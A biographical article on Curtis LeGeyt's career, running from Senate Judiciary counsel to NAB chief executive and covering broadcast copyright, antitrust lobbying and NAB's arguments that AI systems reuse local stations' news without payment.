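# Curtis LeGeyt: from Senate Judiciary counsel to head of the National Association of Broadcasters

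## Education, antitrust practice and the Senate Judiciary Committee, to 2011

Curtis LeGeyt (pronounced LEH-jet) is an American lawyer and lobbyist who has been president and chief executive of the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) since January 2022. NAB is the main Washington trade association for local television and radio stations and the networks that supply them with programmes. Its official biography, *Curtis LeGeyt*, describes him as the stations' "chief advocate". He joined NAB as a lobbyist in 2011 and rose to chief operating officer before taking the top post. Before joining NAB, he practised antitrust law and then worked for Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee.

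Station owners join NAB and help fund it. In return, it lobbies Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, and argues the industry's case in court. It also runs a large trade fair, the NAB Show. Its revenue was about $47 million when it hired LeGeyt (Williams, 2011, *NAB hires Senate Judiciary staffer, promotes lobbyist*). NAB is influential largely because nearly every member of Congress has local stations at home. In a 2021 interview with Paul McLane, the editor of the trade magazine *Radio World*, LeGeyt described an annual "fly-in" that brings some 500 station managers to Washington to meet their own legislators. There were 1,758 full-power television stations and 14,124 full-power radio stations in mid-2008, according to FCC figures cited by the U.S. Copyright Office (2009).

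### How stations are paid, and whom they pay

A local station transmits from a tower to the area around it. Anyone with an antenna can watch or listen for free, and advertisers cover the cost. A network such as NBC or CBS makes or buys programmes and supplies them to stations across the country. It owns some of those stations and signs contracts, called affiliation agreements, with the rest. So a viewer may see the station's own newscast at six and a network drama at eight on the same channel.

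A broadcast station needs a licence from the FCC, which also limits how many stations one company may own. A licence lasts eight years, and the legal test for renewing it is whether the station has served "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". When a student newspaper asked LeGeyt about broadcasters' social responsibility, he pointed to this public interest standard (Kelly, 2025, *Interview with Curtis LeGeyt*).

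Many households get their local channels through cable or satellite companies, which need two permissions to carry a station. The first is for the signal itself. Under a 1992 law, a station can refuse carriage unless the company agrees to terms, usually a monthly fee per subscriber. This right is called retransmission consent. The second permission is for the works inside the signal. A day's schedule contains films, ball games, music and commercials with hundreds of owners, and no cable company could bargain with all of them. Congress therefore wrote a compulsory licence into copyright law, which lets the company carry the programmes on terms set by statute and does not let the owners refuse. The Congressional Research Service (2009) explained that the FCC administers the communications rules and the Copyright Office administers the licences.

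Satellite companies that use the licence for distant stations (those from outside the viewer's own area) pay a set monthly rate for each subscriber who receives each station, with payment due every six months. A company that sends one distant station to 100,000 homes for half a year owes 600,000 times the monthly rate. Cable companies have a separate licence with its own formula, and by early 2009 they had paid nearly $4 billion under it since 1978, according to the U.S. Copyright Office.

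Radio stations mostly pay copyright fees rather than collect them. A recorded song contains two works, the composition and the recording. AM and FM stations pay songwriters when they play a song, but they don't pay the performer or record label. Satellite radio, internet radio and cable music channels pay for both works, as Pollstar's *Performance Rights Act Clears Senate Committee* explained. The payment that AM and FM stations don't make is called the performance royalty, which NAB calls a "performance tax".

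Copyright and antitrust law both come up throughout this account. Copyright gives the maker of a work control over copying, distributing and publicly performing it, so other people have to pay or ask permission. Antitrust law forbids rivals to fix prices, forbids a dominant company to keep its position by unfair means, and lets the government challenge mergers that would leave too little competition. Broadcasters need both kinds of law but also resent their restrictions. They own copyrights in their news but pay to use copyrighted music. They complain about the market power of larger companies, but antitrust law stops competing stations from bargaining as a group.

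### From Providence College to Howrey

LeGeyt graduated from Providence College in Rhode Island in 2000 with a degree in quantitative economics. He was president of the student government in his senior year, and he told Kelly that he spent time in the office of WDOM, the campus radio station, which he remembered as a centre of student life. There is no sign that he planned a career in broadcasting. He first worked as a management consultant at Putnam Associates, then took a law degree at Cornell. NAB's biographies give no year for either, but both must fall between 2000 and 2005.

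That year he joined Howrey LLP, a Washington law firm with a large antitrust practice, where he was an associate until 2009. He worked on antitrust litigation and merger reviews. In a merger review, lawyers and economists try to determine which companies compete with one another and whether the combined firm could raise prices or force worse terms on its suppliers. The same questions come up whenever broadcasters ask to own more stations or say that an online platform has too much power over them.

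He also worked as a staff lawyer on Barack Obama's presidential campaign in 2008. In the release announcing his hiring, NAB (2011) gave dates for his time at Howrey that include the campaign, so he presumably took leave from the firm or did both jobs at once.

### Counsel on the Judiciary Committee

LeGeyt joined the Judiciary Committee's staff in 2009 as counsel to Leahy and later became senior counsel. According to NAB, he advised on intellectual property, antitrust and First Amendment issues affecting technology, telecommunications and entertainment companies.

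Committee counsel do most of the behind-the-scenes work on a bill. They meet the companies and groups it would affect, negotiate wording with other senators' aides, and prepare the chairman for the markup, where the committee amends and votes on the bill. Leahy thanked another of his lawyers, Aaron Cooper, in the Congressional Record (2011) for "countless hours in meetings and briefings" with senators, staff and interested parties.

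The committee mattered to broadcasters because its subjects, as listed in the Congressional Record, included patents, copyrights and trademarks, and the protection of trade against "unlawful restraints and monopolies". It therefore handled compulsory licences, the performance royalty and any change to antitrust law. The Commerce Committee oversaw the FCC and communications law, and the House divided the work in much the same way. At a 2009 hearing on television carriage, one senator remarked that the overlap meant four hearings on the same subject, two in each chamber, according to the transcript in Vote Smart's *Hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee*.

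Leahy's agenda in these years sometimes helped broadcasters and sometimes threatened them. The clearest threat was the Performance Rights Act, which would have made AM and FM stations pay performers and the owners of recordings. Leahy and Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, reintroduced it in February 2009. In his *Statement of The Honorable Patrick Leahy* (2009), Leahy called the existing rule a "glaring inequity". Peters (2009), the head of the Copyright Office, told the committee in *The Performance Rights Act and Parity among Music Delivery Platforms* that the bill was "long overdue", but noted that recordings would still have weaker rights than other kinds of work.

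NAB replied that airplay already rewards performers by promoting them. Leahy accepted that airplay had value but thought it no substitute for payment. At the vote on 15 October 2009, John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, read out warnings from minority broadcasters' organisations. RBR's *Senate panel approves PRA* reported that Leahy answered with a list of other minority organisations that backed the bill and urged NAB to join the negotiations. The committee approved the bill on a voice vote. This was the first time the judiciary committees of both chambers had endorsed the royalty, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *Senate Judiciary Committee Approves Broadcast Performance Royalty* (2009).

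NAB's side had a clear majority in the full House, where about 250 members had signed on to the Local Radio Freedom Act, a nonbinding statement against any such royalty. CommLawBlog's *But the odds are still against PRA enactment* (2009) concluded from this that the royalty bill was almost certain to fail in the House. Neither chamber ever held a floor vote on it. NAB could lose among the copyright specialists and still win if enough members heard from the stations in their districts.

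Leahy and the broadcasters also agreed on some satellite television issues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Satellite Television Extension and Localism Act of 2010 (STELA)* (2010) explained that, without a new law, satellite companies would have lost both their expiring compulsory licence and their statutory relief from retransmission consent. That relief lets a satellite company import a distant network station without its consent for homes that cannot receive the local affiliate by antenna. Leahy was not sure that the licence should be permanent. When his committee approved its version of the bill in 2009, he and Jeff Sessions, the senior Republican, added a study of how to phase out the licence, according to Next TV's *Senate Judiciary Passes Satellite TV Modernization Act*.

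The final law extended the licence to the end of 2014 and corrected the royalty formula in the cable licence. Comcast carried Canadian programmes only to subscribers around Burlington, Vermont, but was charged as if its customers across the northeast received them. Leahy told the Senate that the fix would keep "Hockey Night in Canada" on the air in Burlington without royalties based on viewers in Boston. Another clause lifted a court injunction against DISH Network, a satellite company, in a copyright case, as an incentive for DISH to serve more local markets. In the Congressional Record's *Satellite Television Extension and Localism Act* (2010), Leahy said that he generally opposed such a step but accepted it as part of a compromise among four committees. The president signed the law on 27 May 2010, according to the Benton Institute's *Implementation of the Satellite Television Extension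 and Localism Act of 2010* (2010).

Leahy also wanted to act against foreign websites that sold or streamed pirated films, television and music. American courts could not easily reach their operators. His bills would have let the Attorney General obtain court orders to cut off such a site's American services, such as payment processing. The committee approved the first version by 19 votes to 0 in November 2010, with the entertainment industry in favour and digital rights groups strongly against (Lefkow, *US Senate committee approves online piracy bill*, 2010). The 2011 successor, the PROTECT IP Act, defined a rogue site more narrowly, as Leahy stressed in his *Statement of The Honorable Patrick Leahy* (2011). It too passed the committee. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, blocked both bills before the full Senate could vote on them, arguing that they overreached and threatened the internet (Fisher,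 *Wyden Blocks 'PROTECT IP' Copyright Bill, Citing 'Overreaches' that Threaten the Internet*).

It is hard to say how much of this was LeGeyt's work. All three subjects fall within his brief, but NAB's account of his Senate years lists subject areas but no bills. The one bill on which senators publicly credited him was the America Invents Act, which had little to do with broadcasting. It was the largest change to patent law in about sixty years, giving priority to the first inventor to file for a patent and creating new ways to challenge weak patents. When the Senate first passed it in March 2011, Leahy singled out Cooper and thanked LeGeyt in a second group of aides. Hatch acknowledged LeGeyt's work the same day (Congressional Record, *America Invents Act*, 2011). When the Senate held its final vote in September, which went 89 to 9, Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the committee,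 named just three of Leahy's staff, including LeGeyt (Congressional Record, 2011). These mentions suggest that LeGeyt played a supporting role and that the bill's Republican managers thought well enough of him to credit him unprompted.

### The move to NAB

The patent bill became law on 16 September 2011. Five weeks later NAB announced that LeGeyt would join on 1 November as senior vice president and legislative counsel. He would report to Kelly Cole, who had spent six years as a telecommunications lawyer for the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In the release, Leahy praised LeGeyt's "tremendous work on my intellectual property and antitrust agenda" and predicted that he would be an asset to "my good friend Gordon Smith", NAB's chief executive and a former Republican senator from Oregon.

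Critics of moves like this one worry that the new employer is hiring a former aide for access that ordinary citizens lack, and that aides who hope for an industry job may go easy on that industry while still in public service. The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007 had tightened the rules. Under the Senate's rules, a committee aide who became a lobbyist could not lobby that committee's members or staff for a year. For aides who earned at least 75 percent of a senator's salary, or $130,500 in 2011, the one-year ban covered the whole Senate. Better-paid aides also had to disclose job negotiations and step back from matters where they had a conflict. Which ban applied to LeGeyt depended on his Senate pay, which NAB did not give when it announced the hire. Under either ban, he could lobby the House from his first day and advise colleagues who were lobbying the Senate.

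The usual defence of hiring congressional staff is their expertise. Few people understand how a compulsory licence interacts with retransmission consent, and a trade association that gets it wrong is no use to its members or to Congress. LeGeyt has described himself in these terms, telling McLane that he arrived as "a copyright lawyer and an antitrust lawyer" drawn to the substance of the issues. Smith was franker in 2011, when he said NAB was getting both LeGeyt's "command of communications law" and his standing as a "well-liked and respected Capitol Hill staffer".

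On the public evidence, it seems unlikely that LeGeyt did NAB favours while in office, since Leahy had spent 2009 pushing the bill that radio owners most wanted to stop. The concern that hiring him gave NAB access is harder to dismiss. NAB had lost the royalty vote in the Judiciary Committee, and it now employed someone who knew the committee's lawyers and had worked for the royalty's chief Senate sponsor. NAB evidently thought well of the arrangement, because in January 2017 it hired Garrett Levin, another of Leahy's senior counsels, to work on intellectual property (NAB 2017).

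## From lobbyist to chief operating officer at NAB, 2011 to 2021

LeGeyt spent most of his first decade at NAB in the department that lobbies Congress. He started in November 2011 as senior vice president and legislative counsel under Kelly Cole. In October 2014 NAB created a post for him, senior vice president for public policy, which made him its main contact with the White House and the executive departments. He kept his congressional work and his role in political strategy, according to NAB's *Curtis LeGeyt Promoted to Senior Vice President, Public Policy* (2014). Cole left the next summer to start a consulting firm, and NAB (2015) announced that LeGeyt would succeed her as executive vice president for government relations, in charge of all the department's advocacy.

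He ran the department for four and a half years, and the three achievements that NAB credits to him all date from that time: the "permanent reauthorization" of the satellite television law, $1 billion for stations that had to change channels, and the Music Modernization Act. NAB listed them in 2021 when it named him as its next chief executive, in an announcement republished by ATSC (2021), a broadcast standards body. NAB says he led the lobbying, which is a reasonable claim about the head of the department. His personal contribution is harder to judge because NAB issued its public statements on the satellite and channel-change laws in Gordon Smith's name.

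### The satellite television law

The satellite licence that Congress renewed in 2010 came up for renewal again in 2014 and 2019. By 2019 DISH carried local stations in all 210 US television markets. DirecTV, which AT&T had bought in 2015, carried none in 12 of them, mostly rural places such as Ottumwa, Iowa, and Glendive, Montana. Subscribers there who qualified under the licence got network stations from cities such as New York or Los Angeles instead. In June 2019 Smith told a House subcommittee that DirecTV customers in Ottumwa had recently seen a story about a burning garbage truck in Los Angeles, when the local news was about crop insurance prices (NAB published his testimony).

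DirecTV had two reasons not to offer local stations in these markets. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Act and Communications Act Changes in 2019 Related to Television* explained that a satellite company that carries one local station in a market must also carry every other station there that demands it. The licence for distant signals was also cheap. Next TV's *STELAR to Sunset Dec. 31* (2019) put the government rate at about 18 cents per subscriber, when some stations were getting $2 in negotiations. Robert Folliard of Gray Television, which owned stations in seven of the 12 markets, put it at 28 cents a month. AT&T replied that the law allowed distant signals only in homes that could not receive the local station by antenna, typically a small share of any market.

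NAB was more worried about retransmission consent fees, which had grown from $0.21 billion in 2006 to $12.38 billion in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. Because parts of the satellite law expired every five years, cable and satellite companies had a regular chance to attach changes to a bill that Congress felt it had to pass. In 2014 the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee backed a plan to let subscribers choose and pay for broadcast stations individually. Broadcasters got the plan removed, but the final law stopped separately owned stations in the same market from negotiating together. TVNewsCheck's *NAB Works To Kill Bill That Threatens Retrans* (2019) reported that almost 600 broadcasters went to Capitol Hill in February 2019 to ask Congress to let the law expire. NAB also wanted to end the rule that both sides must negotiate in good faith, which it said had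 brought "no quantifiable benefit".

Outright expiry was going to be difficult because the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee had already described renewal as "must pass". By November NAB had changed course. NAB (2019) still called renewal "unnecessary" but supported a narrow bill from Jerrold Nadler, the New York Democrat who chaired the House Judiciary Committee. Two days later NAB applauded a permanent version of the good-faith rule it had wanted to abolish, calling it "far preferable" to another five-year cycle. LeGeyt later told McLane that "if you can't stop something, you're going to want to shape it", which describes this kind of retreat well.

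President Trump signed the resulting legislation on 20 December 2019. The licence became permanent, but for network stations it now covered only recreational vehicles, commercial trucks and "short markets", which lack one or more of the four main networks. Homes that had qualified because an antenna could not pick up the local station lost eligibility. After 31 May 2020 a satellite company could use the licence only if it served all 210 markets, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Satellite Television Community Protection and Promotion Act of 2019*. The legislation also included a concession from broadcasters, allowing cable and satellite companies with up to 500,000 subscribers to bargain as a group with station owners that reached more than 20 percent of the national audience.

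"Permanent reauthorization" is correct but misleading. NAB spent most of 2019 arguing against any reauthorization. It failed to end the law, but it got a much smaller licence and no more renewal fights every five years, which was most of what it had hoped to gain by ending it. NAB welcomed the end of the renewal cycle when the final text came out that December.

Rural viewers fared much worse. DirecTV gave up the licence rather than add the local stations. Eggerton's *AT&T Strikes Distant-Signal Deals* reported that it made separate deals for distant signals with all the major networks except ABC. AT&T estimated that the change affected tens of thousands of subscribers, according to TV Answer Man's *DIRECTV Loses ABC's 'Distant' Channel, But Keeps Others* (2020). A year later DirecTV still carried no local stations in the 12 markets, which had 510,210 television households in total, according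 to the *Joint Comments* (2021) of the ABC, CBS, FBC and NBC affiliates associations. The associations asked the FCC to require local service as a condition of AT&T's plan to put DirecTV into a separate company.

AT&T now blamed the cost of retransmission consent. The ABC, CBS, FBC and NBC affiliates associations' *Joint Reply* (2021) pointed out that DirecTV had previously blamed a shortage of satellite capacity. It also said that the small indoor antenna DirecTV offered was a poor substitute, since 23 of the 41 full-power stations in those markets broadcast on VHF channels, which need a large outdoor antenna for reliable reception. The stations had an obvious interest in the fees, but their basic complaint was right, because the law had not brought places like Ottumwa the local news NAB had campaigned on.

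LeGeyt's department also had a lot of help. The Copyright Office recommended that the licence expire, and senators from Maine, Wyoming, Montana and Colorado wrote letters in support. The four networks offered a short-term licence to cover the transition, which weakened the argument that viewers would lose network programming.

### Paying for the channel changes

The $1 billion stemmed from a 2012 law in which Congress authorised the FCC to buy airwaves back from television stations and sell them to wireless companies. The auction, which ended in 2017, moved 84 MHz of spectrum to wireless use and raised $19.3 billion in net bids, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *FCC Returns $881 Million in Unused TV Broadcaster Relocation Funds*. The 175 stations that sold received more than $10 billion, though only 41 of them went off the air. Next TV's *FCC Frees Up More Money for TV Station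 Repack* reported that 987 stations were changing channels so that television would fit into a smaller band.

A television station that changes channels may have to buy a new transmitter and antenna. An FM station that shares its tower may have to reduce power or go silent while crews work. Congress had set aside $1.75 billion for full-power stations, a protected class of low-power stations, and the cable and satellite companies that carried them. It had set aside nothing for other low-power stations, FM stations, or translators, which relay signals to remote places.

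The 2018 law added $600 million for that year and $400 million for the next. The $600 million included up to $350 million for the original group, $150 million for low-power stations and translators, $50 million for FM stations, and $50 million to tell viewers about the changes, according to the FCC's *LPTV, TV Translator, and FM Broadcast Station Reimbursement* (2018). The money was in the spending law that contained RAY BAUM's Act, a bill reauthorising the FCC, not in the Act itself.

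This was an easier fight than the satellite law. Broadcasters of every size stood to gain, taxpayers paid, and the House passed RAY BAUM's Act unanimously, as TV Technology's *House Votes Unanimously to Pass RAY BAUM Act* reported. NAB credited the chairmen and senior Democrats of both commerce committees, and Senators Jerry Moran and Brian Schatz for an earlier bill on the subject. When the money came through, NAB (2018) also thanked Leahy, by then vice chairman of the Senate Appropriations Committee. LeGeyt's connection to Leahy, his old boss, may have helped, but it is very unlikely to have decided the outcome.

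The law benefited stations. In February 2022 the FCC raised their allocations from 92.5 to 100 percent of verified cost estimates, according to its *Incentive Auction Task Force and Media Bureau Report on Status* (2022). In August 2026 it returned $881 million in unused money (FCC, 2026). The total available was $2.75 billion, which implies that about $1.87 billion was spent, including payments to the newly eligible stations. There probably was a shortfall, but it was far smaller than the one Congress paid to cover.

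### Music licensing and the performance royalty

The Music Modernization Act of 2018 was mainly about streaming. A service such as Spotify needed a licence to copy each composition and often could not find the owner, so some songwriters went unpaid and sued. The Act created a blanket licence, run by a new collective that streaming services fund. It also made digital services pay for recordings made before 1972, which federal copyright had not covered. The Act benefited songwriters, publishers and older performers, and gave streaming services some protection from lawsuits over past use.

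The Act helped radio stations mostly by not making AM and FM stations pay performers. It also required the Justice Department to notify Congress before asking a court to end its antitrust decrees with ASCAP and BMI, the two largest songwriters' societies. Those decrees matter to stations because they require both societies to license any station that applies, and a court sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. Still, listing the Act among LeGeyt's achievements is generous, because its central bargain was between music publishers and streaming companies.

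The performance royalty gives a better idea of his lobbying, which aimed to keep Congress from adopting it. Record labels and performers were still pressing for the royalty through a coalition called musicFIRST. They argued that stations sell advertising around other people's work. Some countries also withhold royalties from American performers because US stations pay nothing in return.

NAB repeated its old argument about free promotion and also said that a new fee would take money from local stations that provide news and emergency information. The second argument is stronger, at least for small stations. If promotion were enough compensation, broadcasters would have to give up the retransmission consent payments they demand from cable companies, which also promote stations by carrying them to more viewers. The labels' allies in Congress tried to address the concern about cost with the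 American Music Fairness Act, which they introduced in June 2021. NAB opposed the bill even though it would have charged many small stations $500 a year.

NAB's main tool was still the Local Radio Freedom Act, the nonbinding resolution against the royalty. NAB doesn't need Congress to pass it. Station managers ask their representative to cosponsor the resolution, which is easy for the member to do and pleases a business that covers local politics. Once the list approaches 218 names, a majority of the House, party leaders can see that a royalty bill would probably fail and have little reason to schedule a vote. The list expires at the end of each two-year Congress, so the lobbyists have to collect the names again.

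LeGeyt explained the strategy to McLane in June 2021. MusicFIRST had just hired Joe Crowley, a former member of the House Democratic leadership, and LeGeyt expected a renewed push. He wanted enough support for the resolution to persuade the House Judiciary Committee that the royalty was "not something that you ought to use bandwidth on". This strategy can succeed without changing anyone's mind about whether performers deserve payment.

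It also let NAB oppose people whose help it needed on other issues. In November 2019, NAB praised Nadler's satellite bill, and in the same month Nadler introduced a separate bill to make radio stations pay for recordings.

### The pandemic and the succession

NAB (2020) announced on 16 January 2020 that LeGeyt would become chief operating officer on 1 February. He replaced Chris Ornelas, who had held the job since 2011 and was leaving to become general counsel of Beasley Media Group, a radio company. Smith cited LeGeyt's management skills and the department's victories in Congress. The new job covered all of NAB's work. Within weeks, the pandemic had stopped NAB from holding its trade shows in person.

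NAB lost the income from those shows and levied a special charge on its members, whose own advertising revenue had fallen. LeGeyt told McLane that NAB had asked members what level of service they wanted, and that they chose to keep the association "operating at the highest level". He said NAB had also made "tough decisions" internally, but gave no details. He was optimistic about a return to Las Vegas that October, but NAB cancelled the show in September as the Delta variant spread.

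NAB announced in early April 2021 that LeGeyt would succeed Smith on 1 January 2022, with Smith staying on as an adviser until the end of 2024. NAB chose LeGeyt without a traditional search committee. Next TV's *Curtis LeGeyt Preps NAB’s Post-Pandemic Policy Agenda* (2021) reported that he called the choice an "affirmation" of his work with Smith, and that he would be the first Democrat to lead NAB since LeRoy Collins in the early 1960s. LeGeyt played down the party label, telling McLane that NAB had succeeded with support from both Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders.

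In the same interview he said he had arrived as a copyright and antitrust lawyer but had since come to care about the business itself. McLane pressed him on whether large radio groups were abandoning local service by running stations from central offices. LeGeyt said he would judge a station by its programmes, not its physical presence, an answer that suited the large groups among NAB's members.

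Technology seemed to worry him most. He said there was perhaps no "more existential question for radio" than its place in the car dashboard, where drivers could now choose streaming services as easily as a local station. Stations also reached listeners through smart speakers and websites, and the companies that controlled those could decide how easily listeners found them and on what terms. He wanted Congress to help broadcasters negotiate with those companies, and pointed McLane to the JCPA, the bill that would let news outlets bargain jointly with the large platforms.

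## Becoming chief executive, and how AI entered broadcast policy, 2022 to early 2024

LeGeyt took over as president and chief executive on 1 January 2022. In its announcement, NAB (2022) mainly introduced his senior staff, including Michelle Lehman, the head of public affairs, who also became NAB's first chief of staff. The chairman of NAB's board, David Santrella of Salem Media Group, called LeGeyt a "skilled fighter on behalf of broadcasters".

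Six months before the announcement, which contained no policy programme, LeGeyt had told McLane that he wanted Congress to help stations bargain with technology companies. NAB (2023) made the same case in a lobbying sheet a year into his term, complaining that YouTube keeps close to half, or more, of what advertisers pay to appear with stations' videos. When generative AI arrived (systems that produce text, images, audio or video after training on large collections of existing material), NAB added it to this complaint.

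### A bill to let stations bargain together

LeGeyt wanted Congress to help by passing the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA). The American Economic Liberties Project's *Saving the News from Big Tech*, which supported the bill, explained that Section 1 of the Sherman Act bars joint bargaining. If the stations in a state agreed to keep their stories from Google until it paid, they would risk an antitrust suit, while Google can deal with each of them separately.

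The bill would have let broadcasters and publishers form a joint negotiating body. The Washington Examiner's *Senate advances bill meant to boost local and conservative news* (2023) reported a size limit of 1,500 employees for news outlets and named Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, as the companies they would negotiate with. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Urges Congress to Help Preserve Local Journalism* described the terms. The bill would have covered platforms with at least 50 million US users whose owners had sales or a market value above $550 billion, or at least a billion users worldwide. It would have required those platforms to negotiate in good faith and allowed the outlets to jointly withhold their content during the talks without breaching federal or state antitrust law.

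Publishers, but not broadcasters, could demand final-offer arbitration if six months of talks produced no agreement. In this process, each side names a price and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. Broadcasters could sue a platform that broke the negotiating rules, since the bill allowed private lawsuits, according to LegiList's *S 1094*. Otherwise, their main leverage was to withhold their stories, much as a station pulls its signal when a cable company won't pay its retransmission fee.

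That tactic works on cable companies because subscribers miss the football, but it may not work on Facebook. When Canada passed a law in 2023 that required large platforms to pay for news, Meta responded by removing news links. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York, told senators that Facebook lost no traffic while publishers lost up to a third of theirs, and he feared that the JCPA would have a similar effect (*Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee*, 2024). Google did agree to pay Canadian publishers about $75 million, so it would probably have been the better target for American stations. The bill's supporters preferred to talk about Australia, where a similar law had brought in $140 million a year for journalism, according to testimony by Roger Lynch, the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast (InPublishing, *Roger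 Lynch testifies*, 2024).

Other critics objected to who would benefit. Free Press argued in *Senate Judiciary Committee Passes a Bad Journalism Bill* (2023) that the JCPA favoured large, profitable media conglomerates, which include some of NAB's members, over small and noncommercial outlets. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, added in its letter *Oversight of AI* (2024) that the bill would discourage platforms from moderating content and create few new reporting jobs.

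The Senate Judiciary Committee first approved the bill on 22 September 2022 (Next TV, *Senate Judiciary Committee Approves Online News Antitrust Bill*), by 15 votes to 7 (Radio Online, *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act Introduced*). The bill went no further in that Congress. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, reintroduced it in March 2023. The committee approved it again on 15 June by 14 votes to 7, with four Republicans in favour and one Democrat, Alex Padilla of California, against (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Results of Executive Business Meeting*, 2023).

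ProPublica's *S.1094* (2023) lists the bill's last action as its placement on the Senate calendar on 18 July 2023. The full Senate never voted on it, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2025. NAB had the support of a majority of the Judiciary Committee but did not get a floor vote, as had happened to the record labels with the performance royalty.

### The $1.873 billion estimate

NAB's main evidence for the bill was an estimate that stations lose $1.873 billion a year by providing their content to Google Search and Facebook's News Feed. NAB announced the estimate in *Study Finds Technology Platforms’ Market Power, Economic Practices Disadvantage Local Broadcast Journalism* (2021), during the week when broadcasters lobbied Congress. It had commissioned the study from BIA Advisory Services, a media consultancy, which interviewed executives at broadcast groups and then modelled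 the platform practices that affected them most. The industry paid for the study and supplied much of the information, and it stood to gain from a large estimate.

Most of the loss, $1.289 billion, came from "zero-click" searches, in which people read the answer on Google's results page and never visit the station's site. Next TV's *Study* reported a range of $921 million to $1.658 billion for these searches, and $325 million to $585 million for Facebook, with a central figure of $455 million. Both ranges extend about 29 percent above and below the middle, which suggests that BIA applied one margin to both instead of estimating the uncertainty in each. The result also depends on how many people would have visited the station's site if Google had not answered them. Nobody can observe that number, and people who only wanted tomorrow's temperature might not have visited.

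The number is better read as a lobbying estimate than as a measurement, though it has some value because the zero-click problem is real. LeGeyt was still using it in early 2024. In written answers to a senator, he called the 2021 study "a recent report" and did not mention that NAB had paid for it.

### From platforms to AI

Chatbots made the zero-click problem worse. Lynch described an ordinary search result as a "teaser" that encourages the reader to click, whereas a chatbot gives a complete answer and invites more questions.

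NAB first addressed AI publicly in the spring of 2023. Anna Chauvet, its vice president of public policy, spoke at a Copyright Office listening session on AI and audiovisual works, and described her concerns the next day in *AI*, a post on NAB's blog (Chauvet, 2023). She expected stations to use AI to draft commercials, transcribe recordings and write social media posts. But she worried that chatbots would use stations' work without payment and mix it with unverified material, leaving audiences unable to tell the two apart. She also cited "Wolf News", a fictitious outlet whose AI-generated presenters had appeared in a disinformation campaign. Her post already contained most of what LeGeyt told senators over the next eight months.

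He made the case himself on 29 November 2023 at one of the AI Insight Forums, meetings that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held with outside experts and interest groups. In *Written Statement for the AI Insight Forum*, LeGeyt (2023) argued that AI hurt stations because AI companies used their news for free and because AI-generated fakes forced newsrooms to spend more on checking. He concluded that "existing and emerging tech platforms" should pay, grouping AI companies with Google and Facebook.

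### The January 2024 hearing

Six weeks later, on 10 January 2024, LeGeyt testified at a hearing on AI and journalism held by the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft two weeks earlier, accusing them of training models on its articles and offering a competing product. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. LeGeyt (2024), in *Statement of Curtis LeGeyt*, praised award-winning journalism by a station in New Haven and two in St Louis, almost certainly because those cities are in the two senators' home states.

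LeGeyt began his argument with the cost of news. Television stations spent nearly a quarter of their budgets on it between 2013 and 2018, or more than $3 million a year on average. He argued that if AI companies take stories without paying, stations will have less to spend on future stories. This is plausible, but he gave no figure for revenue that any station had lost to AI.

LeGeyt gave more concrete examples of missing attribution. KFVS-TV in Cape Girardeau, Missouri, had found that an AI-powered news app regularly carried its stories and graphics, often without naming the station. An AI tool had answered questions with headlines and stories from a Southern California station without naming or linking to it. In such cases, the station loses a visitor and the reader cannot tell who checked the story.

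LeGeyt also described imitations of presenters. Someone had turned a routine conversation between two television anchors into a racist and antisemitic rant, and the station had to sue a platform to get the video removed. Advertisers had used AI copies of the Univision journalist Jorge Ramos's voice and image to sell financial services and sexual enhancement products. LeGeyt praised the senators drafting the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital replicas of real people, but asked them to protect the First Amendment rights of film and programme makers.

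To show how much work it takes to verify footage, LeGeyt cited a network that had sifted through thousands of videos after the October 2023 attacks on Israel and found only 10 percent "usable or authentic". This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because the rejected videos could include old footage with false captions and genuine videos too blurred to broadcast.

LeGeyt was much more positive about AI inside the newsroom. One broadcaster was exploring turning its journalists' scripts into web stories, another was looking at translation into Spanish, and a third was testing a tool that sorted hundreds of daily emails and social media posts for possible stories. Some stations used AI for commercials and first drafts, which people then reviewed. Jarvis also liked translation, but he thought it irresponsible to use language models "where facts matter", and pointed to the error-filled articles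 that CNET and Gannett had produced with them. LeGeyt answered that journalists stay in charge. He later wrote that AI would "never replace the difficult work done by live journalists", but a trade association cannot promise that on behalf of station owners who want to cut costs.

### The Parkersburg example

One of LeGeyt's examples came from Parkersburg, West Virginia, where Gray Television owned WTAP-TV. When someone asked a "well-known generative AI system" for the latest news in Parkersburg, it returned stories copied almost word for word from WTAP's website. The station had not given permission or been paid.

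An AI system can produce copied text in two ways. The first comes from training, in which a developer runs a model through an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. Sometimes the model memorises passages, and the Copyright Office later concluded that the weights can then contain copies of the works, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. The second is retrieval-augmented generation. A model cannot have memorised coverage of a council meeting held after its training ended, so for recent events the system usually searches the web when the user asks and gives the model text from the pages it finds. Danielle Coffey, who runs the News/Media Alliance, a trade association for more than 2,200 publishers, described this method in *Statement of Danielle Coffey*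 (2024) as combining AI datasets with real-time search results.

Retrieval is the more likely explanation because the user wanted the "latest" news. If so, the system could have copied the station's content even if its developer had never trained a model on WTAP's site. LeGeyt had told the November forum that the example made the "ingestion" of station content "unmistakable", but "ingestion" can mean either training or retrieval. He did not name the system or publish the prompt and the output, so outsiders could not check which process was responsible or how often the copying happened.

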